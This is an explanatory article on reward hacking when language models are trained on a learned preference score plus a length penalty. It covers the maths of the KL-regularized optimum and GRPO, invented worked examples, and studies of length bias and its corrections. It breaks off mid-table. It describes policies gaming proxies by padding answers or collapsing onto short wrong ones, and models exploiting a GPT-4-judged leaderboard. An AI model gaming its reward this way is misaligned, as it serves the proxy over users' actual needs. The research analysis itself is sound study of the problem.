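# Reward hacking under two objectives: a learned preference score against output length

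## What is trained when a preference score and output length are both rewarded?

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a system earns a high reward by doing something its designers did not want. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, a reward function scores the result, and an update makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Language models can fail in the same way, and developers often train them on several rewards at once. For example, one reward may be a learned estimate of how much people would like an answer, and another may be a count of its tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model produces one after another. The two can conflict, because learned estimates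 tend to be higher for longer answers and every token takes time and money to produce.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Training changes this distribution, which is called the model's policy. Reinforcement learning starts from a base model, also called the reference policy. Developers have usually fine-tuned the base model on example answers, so it already produces usable text.

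### The preference score

Developers have no formula for the quality of an answer, so they estimate it from comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The language model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person (or, in some pipelines, another AI model) picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, then learns to predict these choices. It often starts as a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, the preference score.

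The training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. If two answers have scores s₁ and s₂, the probability that a judge picks the first is

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂))).

A one-point lead gives an answer a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the answer the judge picked. Minimising the loss over many comparisons fits the scores to the judge's choices.

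This formula uses only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would fit the data equally well, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning on its own and can't be compared with a 2.0 on another prompt. The score also predicts only which answers judges choose, so where judges often pick a fluent wrong answer over a terse right one, a well-trained reward model will score the wrong answer higher.

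### The length term

The simplest way to bring length in is to subtract it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a model on

R = preference score − λ × tokens / 100.

Each of the two terms is a component, and R, the combined reward, is the single number that training maximises. The factor λ sets how much the score must rise to offset added length. At λ = 0.5, an answer that runs 200 tokens longer has to score a full point higher to earn the same combined reward. The right size for λ depends on the scale of the reward model, so the values that Lamparth and colleagues used (0, 4 and 8) do not carry over to another one. Weighted sums can also have more than two components. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) adds up accuracy, format and length, and includes the length penalty partly because model-based rewards on open-ended tasks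 are easy to exploit.

Developers can also control length without a straight-line penalty. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three methods. ThinkPrune cuts off training samples at a maximum length and leaves the reward formula unchanged. L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalizes outputs that are longer or shorter than it. A method from the Kimi team rewards an answer for being shorter than other answers to the same problem. The open-weight model *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) also uses a relative penalty, but only on successful answers to prompts where a large enough share of the attempts succeed. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) applies no penalty within a tolerance band around the length of a reference reply, and penalizes replies below the band more than replies above it.

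Training can also reward length. In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, answers kept shrinking during training while the accuracy reward went up, and many of the short answers were incomplete. The remedy was a penalty on wrong answers shorter than the shortest correct answer to the same prompt. So the sign of the length term depends on whether answers grow or shrink in a particular training run. The calculations below use the linear penalty because it is the easiest to analyse.

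### The objective and its optimum

Training rarely maximises R alone. The usual objective is

average R over the policy's answers − β × KL(policy ‖ base model).

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the base model's. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy moves probability onto answers that the base model seldom gives. The factor β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate and to stop it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

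This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

optimal probability = base probability × exp(R/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) sets it out. For any policy q, a little algebra turns the objective into β log Z − β KL(q ‖ optimal policy). The first term does not depend on q. The divergence in the second is never negative and reaches zero only when q is the optimal policy, so no other policy does as well. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory of the 2000s, results that the literature on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered.

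Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z. The odds between the two answers are then their odds under the base model multiplied by exp(difference in R / β). At β = 0.5, a one-point lead in R multiplies the odds by about 7.4. A constant added to every answer's reward cancels out, as it did in the comparisons. Multiplying all rewards by some factor, as Lamparth and colleagues note, has the same effect as dividing β by that factor. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies. An answer with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability whatever its reward.

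### An invented example

Suppose a prompt has only four possible answers. All the numbers here are invented. The true reward is what the designers want, and no component measures it exactly. In this example, it covers the worth of the answer but not the cost of computing it.

| Answer | Base probability | Tokens | Preference score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, concise and right | 0.30 | 150 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
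| B, long and thorough | 0.30 | 300 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| C, padded | 0.10 | 500 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| D, short and wrong | 0.30 | 50 | 0.6 | 0 |

The preference score correctly ranks B above A but wrongly ranks C highest. The base model's answers average a preference score of 1.33, a length of 200 tokens and a true reward of 0.71.

With β = 0.5 and λ = 1, answer A has a combined reward of 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5. Dividing by β gives −1, and exp(−1) is 0.368. Multiplying this by the base probability of 0.30 gives a weight of 0.110. The same steps for the other answers give the table below, where the weights add up to Z = 0.518.

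| Answer | R at λ = 1 | exp(R/β) | × base probability | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 0.368 | 0.110 | 0.213 |
| B | −1.0 | 0.135 | 0.041 | 0.078 |
| C | −2.5 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| D | 0.1 | 1.221 | 0.366 | 0.707 |

Answer D now has a probability of 71%. Weighting each column of the first table by these probabilities gives an average score of 0.80, an average length of 91 tokens and an average true reward of 0.31. Repeating the calculation for two smaller penalties gives the following results.

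| Policy | A | B | C | D | Score | Tokens | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.33 | 200 | 0.71 |
| Optimum, λ = 0 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 2.11 | 369 | 0.85 |
| Optimum, λ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.36 | 198 | 0.76 |
| Optimum, λ = 1 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 91 | 0.31 |

With no penalty, the padded answer C grows from 10% to 43% of the output. The true reward still rises, because B also grows and the wrong answer D nearly disappears. A penalty of 0.5 removes most of the padding but returns D to its starting share, and doubling the penalty makes D the dominant answer.

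### How training approaches the optimum

A real model has too many possible answers to compute Z, so training samples some of them and adjusts the policy. A common algorithm for this is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, the current policy produces a group of answers, 64 in the original experiments, and the reward function scores each one. GRPO computes an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the basic version, every token in the answer receives that advantage. An update then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, with a limit on how far one step can move the policy. The KL penalty is a separate term in the loss. PPO, the older method, gets its point of comparison from a second network of about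 the same size as the policy. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need that network.

If a group held each of the four invented answers once, at λ = 1 the mean reward would be −0.975 and the standard deviation 0.96, giving advantages of 0.49 for A, −0.03 for B, −1.58 for C and 1.12 for D. D, the short wrong answer, would get the strongest upward push. Dividing by the standard deviation also rescales the reward for each prompt, which has the same effect as changing β between prompts. The closed-form optimum is therefore exact for the objective but only a rough description of a GRPO run.

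### Better on both components

The Pareto frontier is the set of policies for which no component can improve without lowering another. The base model in the example is not on it, since the optimum at λ = 0.5 has a slightly higher score and slightly fewer tokens.

When policies can mix answers, a policy that always gives the concise right answer can fall off the frontier. Always giving that answer, A, earns a preference score of 1.0 at 150 tokens. Giving D 62% of the time and B 38% of the time averages 1.13 at 145 tokens, which is better on both components, but the mixture's true reward is 0.46, compared with 1.0 for always giving A. Being on the frontier is evidence of a high true reward only to the extent that preference score and length track the true reward.

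Developers know the frontier between quality and length only from the policies that somebody has trained, so they can mistake the weakness of one method for an unavoidable tradeoff. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B on open-ended prompts with a learned preference score. Training on that score alone gave an average benchmark result of 32.0 at 4,207 tokens per answer. Adding an existing length-control method called GRLC gave 29.1 at 2,877 tokens. Their own method, which adds a bonus for brevity only to answers whose preference score already gives them a positive advantage, reached 32.3 at 2,845 tokens, so shorter answers did not require the loss seen under GRLC. Another language model, GPT-4.1, judged part of the benchmark results, so the measure of quality is itself an estimate.

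### When a conflict counts as reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition in this area. Take two reward functions, and write J₁ and J₂ for the average reward that a policy earns under each. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of rewards is hackable if some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other, and unhackable if no such change exists. In the example, the preference score and the true reward are a hackable pair, because switching from always choosing B to always choosing C raises the score from 2.0 to 2.5 and cuts the true reward from 1.2 to 0.5.

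Almost every pair of rewards is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies contains an open region, where every small adjustment of the probabilities stays inside the set, then two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because average reward is linear in how often a policy does each thing. If two non-constant linear functions don't increase in exactly the same direction, some small step raises one and lowers the other. The set of all policies that give every answer some positive probability is such a region, and so is the set of policies that come close to the best possible proxy reward. A finite set of policies can allow other unhackable pairs. For example, if a robot either cleans a room or does not, and three rooms matter equally, then rewarding it for two of the rooms is unhackable. Rewarding it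 for only one is hackable, because the reward would rank cleaning that room above cleaning the other two.

The definition is deliberately strict, and its authors call it arguably too strict. Two rewards count as hackable if a harmful step exists, whether or not training would ever take it. Hackability, they write, is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition is also symmetric, because it doesn't mark either reward as the true one. The preference score and the length penalty are therefore also a hackable pair, since moving from A to B raises the score and worsens the length, but nobody would call that hacking. The definition treats three situations alike, and they need separate names.

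A trade-off is intended if the designers would accept it knowing its terms. In the example, going from λ = 0 to λ = 0.5 lowers true reward by 0.09 and saves 171 tokens per answer, which a company that pays for those tokens may accept. The same kind of result can be disappointing when the aim was different. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports that reasoning grew much longer during training, and that the researchers added a length penalty because they suspected reward hacking. Reasoning became much shorter, but accuracy on their benchmark fell from 24.6 to 20.9, so at least some of the extra length had been useful.

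One component can also improve at the other's expense without anyone having chosen that trade-off. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of such training, describes a reward that adds up five independent terms, so a model can earn points for looking like a good agent whether or not its answer is correct. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports an extreme case in a model trained against a judge with a length term in the reward, where rewarding the shortest reasoning trace drove reasoning to zero. However, a loss on one component is not necessarily harmful. In the example, answers nearly double in length at λ = 0 and the true reward goes up.

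In the harmful case, which is what reward hacking ordinarily means, the combined reward rises while the true reward falls. At λ = 1 the base model's combined reward is 1.33 − 2.00 = −0.67, and at the optimum it is 0.80 − 0.91, or −0.12 (calculated before rounding). The KL penalty subtracts another 0.21, which still leaves the full objective well above its starting value. The true reward drops from 0.71 to 0.31. A developer who tracked the two components separately would at least notice the falling preference score. They would have no such warning in the move from always A to the mixture of D and B, because both components improve while the true reward falls by more than half.

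Lamparth and colleagues measured something close to the λ = 1 case in a real model. They trained the small open-weight model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and the linear penalty, using four random seeds for each λ. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but accuracy on open factual questions fell. Without the penalty, accuracy stayed at the base model's level, so they attribute the drop to the penalty rather than to reinforcement learning itself. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed the drop.

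## Why do preference scores favour long answers?

In the invented example, the preference score rises almost in step with the length of the base model's answers. The Pearson correlation between the two is 0.98, where 1 means a perfect rising straight line and 0 means no linear relation. The true reward also tends to be higher for longer answers, but its correlation with length is only 0.51. The score's link with length is therefore partly real quality and partly error. Real reward models probably mix the two as well, and developers can't separate them by inspection because they never observe the true reward.

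### Longer answers win more comparisons

The link between preference scores and length begins in the preference data. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted how often the longer of two answers was preferred in three public datasets. The longer answer won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, where people compared long answers to open questions, and 59.6% in Stack, which ranks answers to technical questions by their upvotes. It won 63.1% of the time in RLCD, although no judge compared those answers. A language model wrote both answers in each RLCD pair, one of them under a prompt meant to make it worse (for example, an instruction to be unhelpful), and the dataset counts the other as preferred.

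A longer answer may win because it contains more, so these shares don't prove that judges are biased. RLCD also shows that preferred answers can be longer even when nobody has preferred length. Still, *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem largely to human raters who favour longer answers. It notes that AI judges favour them too, and that some open models exploited this to rise on a public leaderboard judged by GPT-4. This evidence is indirect, and a direct test would show judges the same content at two lengths.

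### Reward models learn the shortcut

A reward model can turn a weak preference for longer answers in its training data into a strong one in its scores. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on the three datasets, sampled eight answers to each prompt and measured the correlation between score and length within each set of eight. The correlation averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, where the longer answer had won only 56% of the comparisons.

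Researchers tracked how confidently the reward model predicted each training comparison over several passes through the data. For most comparisons, the confidence stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. The longer answer had won in most of the comparisons that the model predicted confidently and correctly. Its confident mistakes were overwhelmingly comparisons that the shorter answer had won. Length is easy for a network to detect, and the longer answer wins slightly more often than not, so length can dominate the score when the network fails to learn subtler features.

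Reinforcement learning then magnifies the tendency again. Suppose a reward model has learned only that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it scores the longer answer higher by ln(0.557/0.443), or 0.23 points. Singhal and colleagues trained with β = 0.04, and at that setting the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.23/0.04), or about 300. A real run stops well short of the optimum, but a slight preference for length in the data can still make the policy almost certain to produce the longer answer.

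### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues used these scores to train Llama-7B models with PPO. Answers grew on all three datasets and more than doubled in length on WebGPT. To see how much of the rise in score came from length, they sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and measured the rise within each bucket. On WebGPT, the rise within buckets made up only 2% of the total. That figure is based on little data, because training lengthened the answers so much that few buckets held answers from both before and after it. Tripling the KL penalty kept the lengths closer together and raised the figure to 15%.

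They also replaced the preference score with a reward that ignored content altogether:

length reward = 1 − |tokens / target − 1|.

This reward peaks at a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, then compared each trained model with its base model on 500 prompts per dataset. A further comparison used the longest of eight answers sampled from the base model.

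| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, base model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Tokens, trained on preference score | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Tokens, trained on length reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Tokens, longest of eight | 141 | 249 | 117 |
| Share of score gain within length buckets | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, trained on preference score | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, trained on length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
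| Win rate, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Models trained only on length came within two points of those trained on the preference score on every dataset. But the last row suggests that the simulated annotators were not judging by length alone. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer than the answers of the model trained on length, but it did much worse. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only run on RLCD similarly lengthened answers from 98 to 163 tokens and lowered the win rate from 64% to 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages easy ways of adding length, such as repetition, so the model has to write more descriptive text instead.

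The result is therefore stronger evidence about the reward models than about the judges. On these datasets, a learned preference score gave the policy little useful guidance except to write somewhat longer answers. The models were small and the experiments date from 2023, so the exact percentages are of historical interest.

Changing the training settings did not stop answers from getting longer. Singhal and colleagues tried a stronger KL penalty, rescaled rewards, a length penalty and omitting long answers from the updates. In every run that trained successfully, answers were still longer than the base model's, and the preference score was lower than under ordinary PPO. Training with the length penalty failed on two of the three datasets.

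Changing the comparisons worked better on at least one dataset. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On Stack, this cut the correlation between score and length from 0.55 to −0.09. The resulting policy wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the base model's, and beat the policy trained on the ordinary score 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model predicted only 52.6% of the judges' choices, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. Singhal and colleagues conclude that reward models are the main source of the bias, but balancing the data does not reliably remove it.

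### How the update itself affects length

Answers can also grow longer for reasons unrelated to the reward model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) traces one such effect to GRPO's loss, which averages over the tokens of each answer. Each token in a longer answer therefore gets a smaller share of the advantage.

Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens while the other has 400. Dividing the advantage by length gives each token −0.01 in the short answer and −0.0025 in the long one, so the update discourages the long answer only a quarter as strongly. For correct answers, the same division encourages the short one more. The policy therefore drifts toward shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

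Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), which drops the divisions by length and by the group's standard deviation. They compared the two algorithms by training the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers got longer under both as the reward rose. Under GRPO, they kept getting longer after the gains in reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth, and its wrong answers on benchmarks were much shorter. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

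PPO's formula has no such division, but Liu and colleagues found it in the code of all five open-source implementations they checked. One of these was TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues had used, so some of the growth in length in the 2023 runs may have come from the code. The division was probably not the main cause on Stack, where changing only the reward model's training data made the answers shorter than the base model's.

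With a preference score, dividing by length could even work against padding. In a group that holds each of the four invented answers once, with no length penalty, the padded answer C has an advantage of 1.28, about twice the thorough answer B's 0.63. Dividing each advantage by the answer's length, 500 tokens for C and 300 for B, reduces the ratio to 1.2. Long answers that score below average would still be penalised less per token than short ones. Experiments with verified maths answers can't show how these effects balance when the reward is a learned score.

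### ODIN: a separate output for length

If the reward model causes most of the bias, developers could try to take length out of the score before they train the policy. One approach is to train a second component that absorbs the effect of length, then discard it. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) paired a reward model of 7 billion parameters with one of 560 million. They added random noise to the small model's input, which blurs the meaning of the text but leaves its length intact. They then trained the two models together to predict the judges' choices. The small model could already account for choices that followed length, so training put less pressure on the large one to learn that pattern. Only the large model supplied the reward for PPO.

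Chen and colleagues built the same idea into a single network. ODIN's reward model has two heads, final layers that each turn the network's internal features into one number. The quality head outputs Q and the length head outputs L. Training minimises a sum of three terms.

The ranking loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with the sum Q + L in place of a single score. It uses the sum because judges' choices partly follow length. L can account for that part, leaving Q to fit the rest.

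The length loss is

|corr(Q, tokens)| − corr(L, tokens),

where corr is the Pearson correlation over a training batch. It reaches its minimum of −1 when Q has no linear relation to length and L follows length perfectly. Chen and colleagues compute it once for the preferred answers and once for the rejected ones.

The orthogonality loss is the absolute value of the dot product of the two heads' weight vectors. It pushes the heads to use different directions in the features. A quality head with all-zero weights would satisfy both the length loss and the orthogonality loss, so the method also normalises the weights. Chen and colleagues added the three terms without further tuning, then discarded L and trained the policy on Q alone.

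ODIN adds no length coefficient to reinforcement learning, whereas a linear penalty requires someone to choose λ. Chen and colleagues point out that the relation between score and length keeps changing during training, as the policy's answers change. In the invented example, the best-fitting line of score against length rises by 0.48 points per 100 tokens over the base model's answers, but by only 0.35 over the answers of the optimal policy at λ = 0. A penalty that exactly cancels the slope at the start would therefore be too strong later.

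The experiments used the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna-7B and OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. GPT-4 compared each trained policy with the base model on 300 open-ended prompts, seeing every pair of answers in both orders. From this came a win score:

win score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / prompts.

GPT-4 may itself favour longer answers, so a higher win score alone would be weak evidence that a method is better. Chen and colleagues therefore trained many policies per method with different settings and plotted each policy's win score against its average length. A method counts as better if its best policies score higher than another method's at the same length.

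By this test, ODIN beat the ordinary reward model with both PPO and a simpler algorithm called ReMax, at all average lengths from 210 tokens up (the base model averaged 220), even though the ordinary reward model was tuned over a larger set of settings, including length penalties and caps on the reward. Eight college students also compared policies of similar average length. At each of three lengths, they preferred ODIN's policies to those trained with a length penalty. Scores on four standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning stayed at or slightly above the base model's.

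The reward model itself changed less than these results might suggest. Q had a correlation of −0.03 with length and predicted 69.2% of the judges' choices, compared with 70.1% for the ordinary model. When judges had preferred the longer answer, Q matched their choice 82.4% of the time. When they had preferred the shorter one, it did so only 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3% for the ordinary model but still worse than chance. The longer answer won in 66% of the test pairs, so Q must have scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary model.

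A score can be uncorrelated with length and still usually pick the longer answer, because the length loss compares answers to different prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss ignores any constant added to all the scores for one prompt. A network could therefore lower its scores on every prompt that tends to get long answers, which would bring the correlation over the batch to zero, and still prefer the longer of two answers to the same prompt. The results don't show that ODIN's network did this, but it would explain the figures. Only the preference within a prompt affects the optimal policy.

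### FiMi-RM: fitting a curve

The Pearson correlation can also miss curved relations. If answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens score 0, 1 and 0, the correlation between length and score is zero, although length predicts the score exactly. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces FiMi-RM, a method designed to remove both curved and linear relations.

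Training has three stages. The first produces an ordinary reward model, bias included. In the second, a small network learns to predict that model's scores from length. It sees only the token count, which it expands into 32 numbers so that it can fit a curve, and it learns to maximise the correlation between its predictions and the actual scores. In the third stage, the reward model resumes training on

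Bradley-Terry loss + |corr(score, predicted score)|.

The second term discourages the reward model from giving scores that the small network can predict from length. This changes the reward model's bias, so the two networks train in alternating turns of eight steps each, which lets the small network keep refitting the curve.

For the ordinary reward model, the fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, dipping slightly in some cases. A linear penalty that matches the early slope would therefore penalise long answers too heavily, and one that matches the average slope would leave some of the bias among short answers.

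Zhao and colleagues tested the method on conversations from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, in which people had preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. The table gives their results for reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B. The fourth column is calculated from the second and third. For the last two columns, each reward model chose the best of eight answers per prompt, and GPT-4 compared the chosen answers with those of the base model. The win rate includes a statistical correction for GPT-4's bias towards longer answers.

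| Reward model | Agrees when people preferred the longer | Agrees when people preferred the shorter | Picks the longer | Corrected win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | about 65% | 68.3% | 148 |
| Linear penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | about 63% | 69.2% | 144 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | about 63% | 71.4% | 115 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | about 57% | 72.6% | 125 |

FiMi-RM picked the longer answer about as often as people did, while the other reward models picked it more often than people did. Its overall agreement with people's choices barely fell, from 70.1% to 69.8%. On a second model, Gemma2-9B, its corrected win rate was 66.7%, compared with 62.9% for the ordinary reward model and 63.5% for ODIN.

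Choosing the best of eight answers is a milder test than reinforcement learning because it only selects among answers that the base model already gives. Zhao and colleagues also used the reward models to relabel 8,000 existing pairs of answers and trained policies directly on the new labels. FiMi-RM again gave the best corrected win rates. This test is milder too, because the policy doesn't repeatedly produce new answers, receive scores for them and adapt. Zhao and colleagues left out PPO, a reinforcement learning method, because of the computing it needs and its sensitivity to settings. Their results therefore don't show whether the corrected score stays reliable when a policy is trained to maximise it and can learn to exploit the score's remaining errors.

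### Independence from length

A more demanding aim is a score that would stay the same if an answer's length changed but everything relevant to its quality did not. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call this counterfactual invariance in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. Training for it directly would require pairs of answers that differ only in length, which are very hard to construct. The researchers therefore make the score statistically independent of length, a weaker condition that any invariant score must meet.

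In practice, the method sorts answers into bins by length and penalises differences between the score distributions of each pair of bins. Its measure, maximum mean discrepancy, compares whole distributions, so it can detect curved relations and differences in spread as well as straight-line trends. In tests with Llama-3 8B, policies trained on these scores achieved better win rates for their length than policies trained on an ordinary score with a length penalty. Stronger regularisation also made the reward model rank shorter answers higher. But independence is necessary but not sufficient for invariance, so a score can meet the condition without ignoring length in the intended sense.

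### When length is part of quality

The link between score and length is only partly an error, though all of these methods treat it as one to be removed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether human preferences are independent of length. People often rate a thorough explanation with supporting evidence above a brief, vague one, and users sometimes ask for detail.

In the invented example, a developer would have to subtract 0.48 points per 100 tokens to remove the linear relation between score and length over the base model's answers. The concise right answer A would then score 0.28, below the short wrong answer D at 0.36. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy under the corrected score gives the padded answer C 6% of the time, down from 43% without the correction, but D's share rises from 3% to 28%. Average length falls from 369 to 206 tokens, and the true reward falls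 from 0.85 to 0.78, because the correction removes real information along with the error. Even a reward model that reported the true reward exactly would correlate with length, and correcting it in the same way would put the concise answer A above the better answer B.

The small losses in accuracy under ODIN and FiMi-RM are weak evidence that little information is lost in practice, because accuracy here means agreement with judges who may be biased themselves. If a correction makes a reward model disagree with a judge who chose the longer answer, the accuracy figure is the same whether the judge was swayed by length or was right. The improved win rates at a given length are better evidence that the corrections do more good than harm on average, although they depend on GPT-4's judgement and on comparisons run by the methods' own developers.

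Some methods still let the score reward useful length. Wang and colleagues tested a variant that requires the score to be independent of length only within the preferred answers and within the rejected ones. If preferred answers are generally longer, the score may still rise with length overall. This keeps the information in the judges' choices, along with any bias they contain. ALBM, a 2025 method by Bu and colleagues, makes the correction depend on the prompt. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, a separate component analyses the prompt and reweights the reward. The reward can then favour different lengths for a request for a detailed explanation and a yes-or-no question, which a single correction for all prompts cannot do. The difficulty is that this component has to estimate how much length each request deserves.

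## How can a sum of two rewards serve only one of them?

A developer can correct the preference score for length bias, subtract a length penalty, and still train on only one of the two rewards. The combined reward can rise while one component stays flat or falls. Which component gains depends on how much each varies between answers to the same prompt, and on whether they vary together. Their average size doesn't matter. If every answer to a prompt had the same preference score, however high, the score would cancel out and length alone would decide which answers training reinforced.

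### Which component the update follows

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a component's influence by its correlation with the GRPO advantage. Write R₁ and R₂ for two components, σ₁ and σ₂ for their standard deviations within a group of answers, and σ for the standard deviation of their sum. The covariance of R₁ with the sum is the variance of R₁ plus its covariance with R₂, and subtracting the group's mean doesn't change it. Dividing by the standard deviations gives the correlation:

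corr(R₁, advantage) = (σ₁² + Cov(R₁, R₂)) / (σ₁ × σ).

With more components, the numerator includes the covariance of R₁ with each of the others. The theorem assumes an infinitely large group. In a small group, the formula holds for the group's own variances and covariances, which change from sample to sample.

Suppose the two components are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their sum has a standard deviation of √26, or 5.10. The first component's correlation with the advantage is 1/5.10 = 0.20, and the second's is 5/5.10 = 0.98, so the update follows the second component almost exactly.

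Conflict between the components makes this worse. With standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of −0.5, the covariance is −1, which cancels the first component's variance of 1. Its correlation with the advantage is then exactly 0, while the second component's is 0.87. In general, if ρ is the correlation between the two components, the numerator is σ₁(σ₁ + ρσ₂), which is negative when

ρ < −σ₁/σ₂.

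Below that point, training pushes the first component down, even though it has a positive sign in the combined reward. A correlation can't be lower than −1, so this can happen only to the component that varies less.

Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, has the same weakness, because dividing every advantage in a group by the same number doesn't change the correlations. Ichihara and colleagues prove the same formula for Dr. GRPO. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) give an example in *CorrGRPO* with three components, where the third is nearly uncorrelated with the other two but supplies 91.1% of the variance of the sum.

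These correlations describe a single update. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a result that connects them to the trained policy. Their subject is the tendency of models to agree with users' false beliefs, but the result covers any measurable property g of an answer. When the KL penalty is strong, moving from the base model to the optimal policy changes the average of g by approximately

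Cov(g, R) / β,

with the covariance taken over the base model's answers. Setting g = R₁ gives the same numerator as before. A component that correlates negatively with the advantage at the start of training therefore also ends up lower at the optimum, provided β is large. With a weaker KL penalty, a few answers with very high rewards can reverse the direction.

### The running example

Over the base model's answers in the invented example, the preference score has a variance of 0.464, length in hundreds of tokens has a variance of 1.95, and their covariance is 0.93. The covariances with the combined reward are therefore

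- for the score, 0.464 − 0.93λ
- for length, 0.93 − 1.95λ.

The table shows how the preference score and output length each correlate with the advantage in a large group of the base model's answers. The score's correlation becomes negative above a penalty weight λ of about 0.50, so a heavier penalty pushes the score down. The length correlation is positive below about 0.48, so a lighter penalty lets answers grow. Both components improve only in the narrow range between these values.

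| λ | Preference score | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | −0.91 |
| 0.5 | −0.01 | 0.22 |
| 1 | −0.92 | 0.98 |

The approximation predicts the direction of change better than its size. At β = 0.5, the exact optimum has a lower score than the base model once λ exceeds 0.52, close to the predicted 0.50. At λ = 1, however, the score falls by 0.53, while the approximation predicts 0.93.

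The same calculation for the true reward gives a covariance of 0.20 − 0.36λ, which becomes negative when λ is above about 0.56. A developer can estimate the first two covariances from the base model's answers before training starts, but estimating the third requires an independent measure of quality.

### Translations that were easy to read

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on machine translation, using the sum of two rewards. BLEURT, a learned metric, scored accuracy, and a second metric scored readability. They trained small models of about 3 billion parameters to translate from English into Japanese or Chinese, then tested them on a newer set of texts. GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with the base model's, considering both accuracy and readability. The table gives the results for ordinary GRPO. Higher readability scores mean easier text, but the Japanese and Chinese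 scales are different.

| Language and model | Accuracy, base → GRPO | Readability, base → GRPO | Win rate against base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Sarashina | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.70 → 0.86 | 66.0% |
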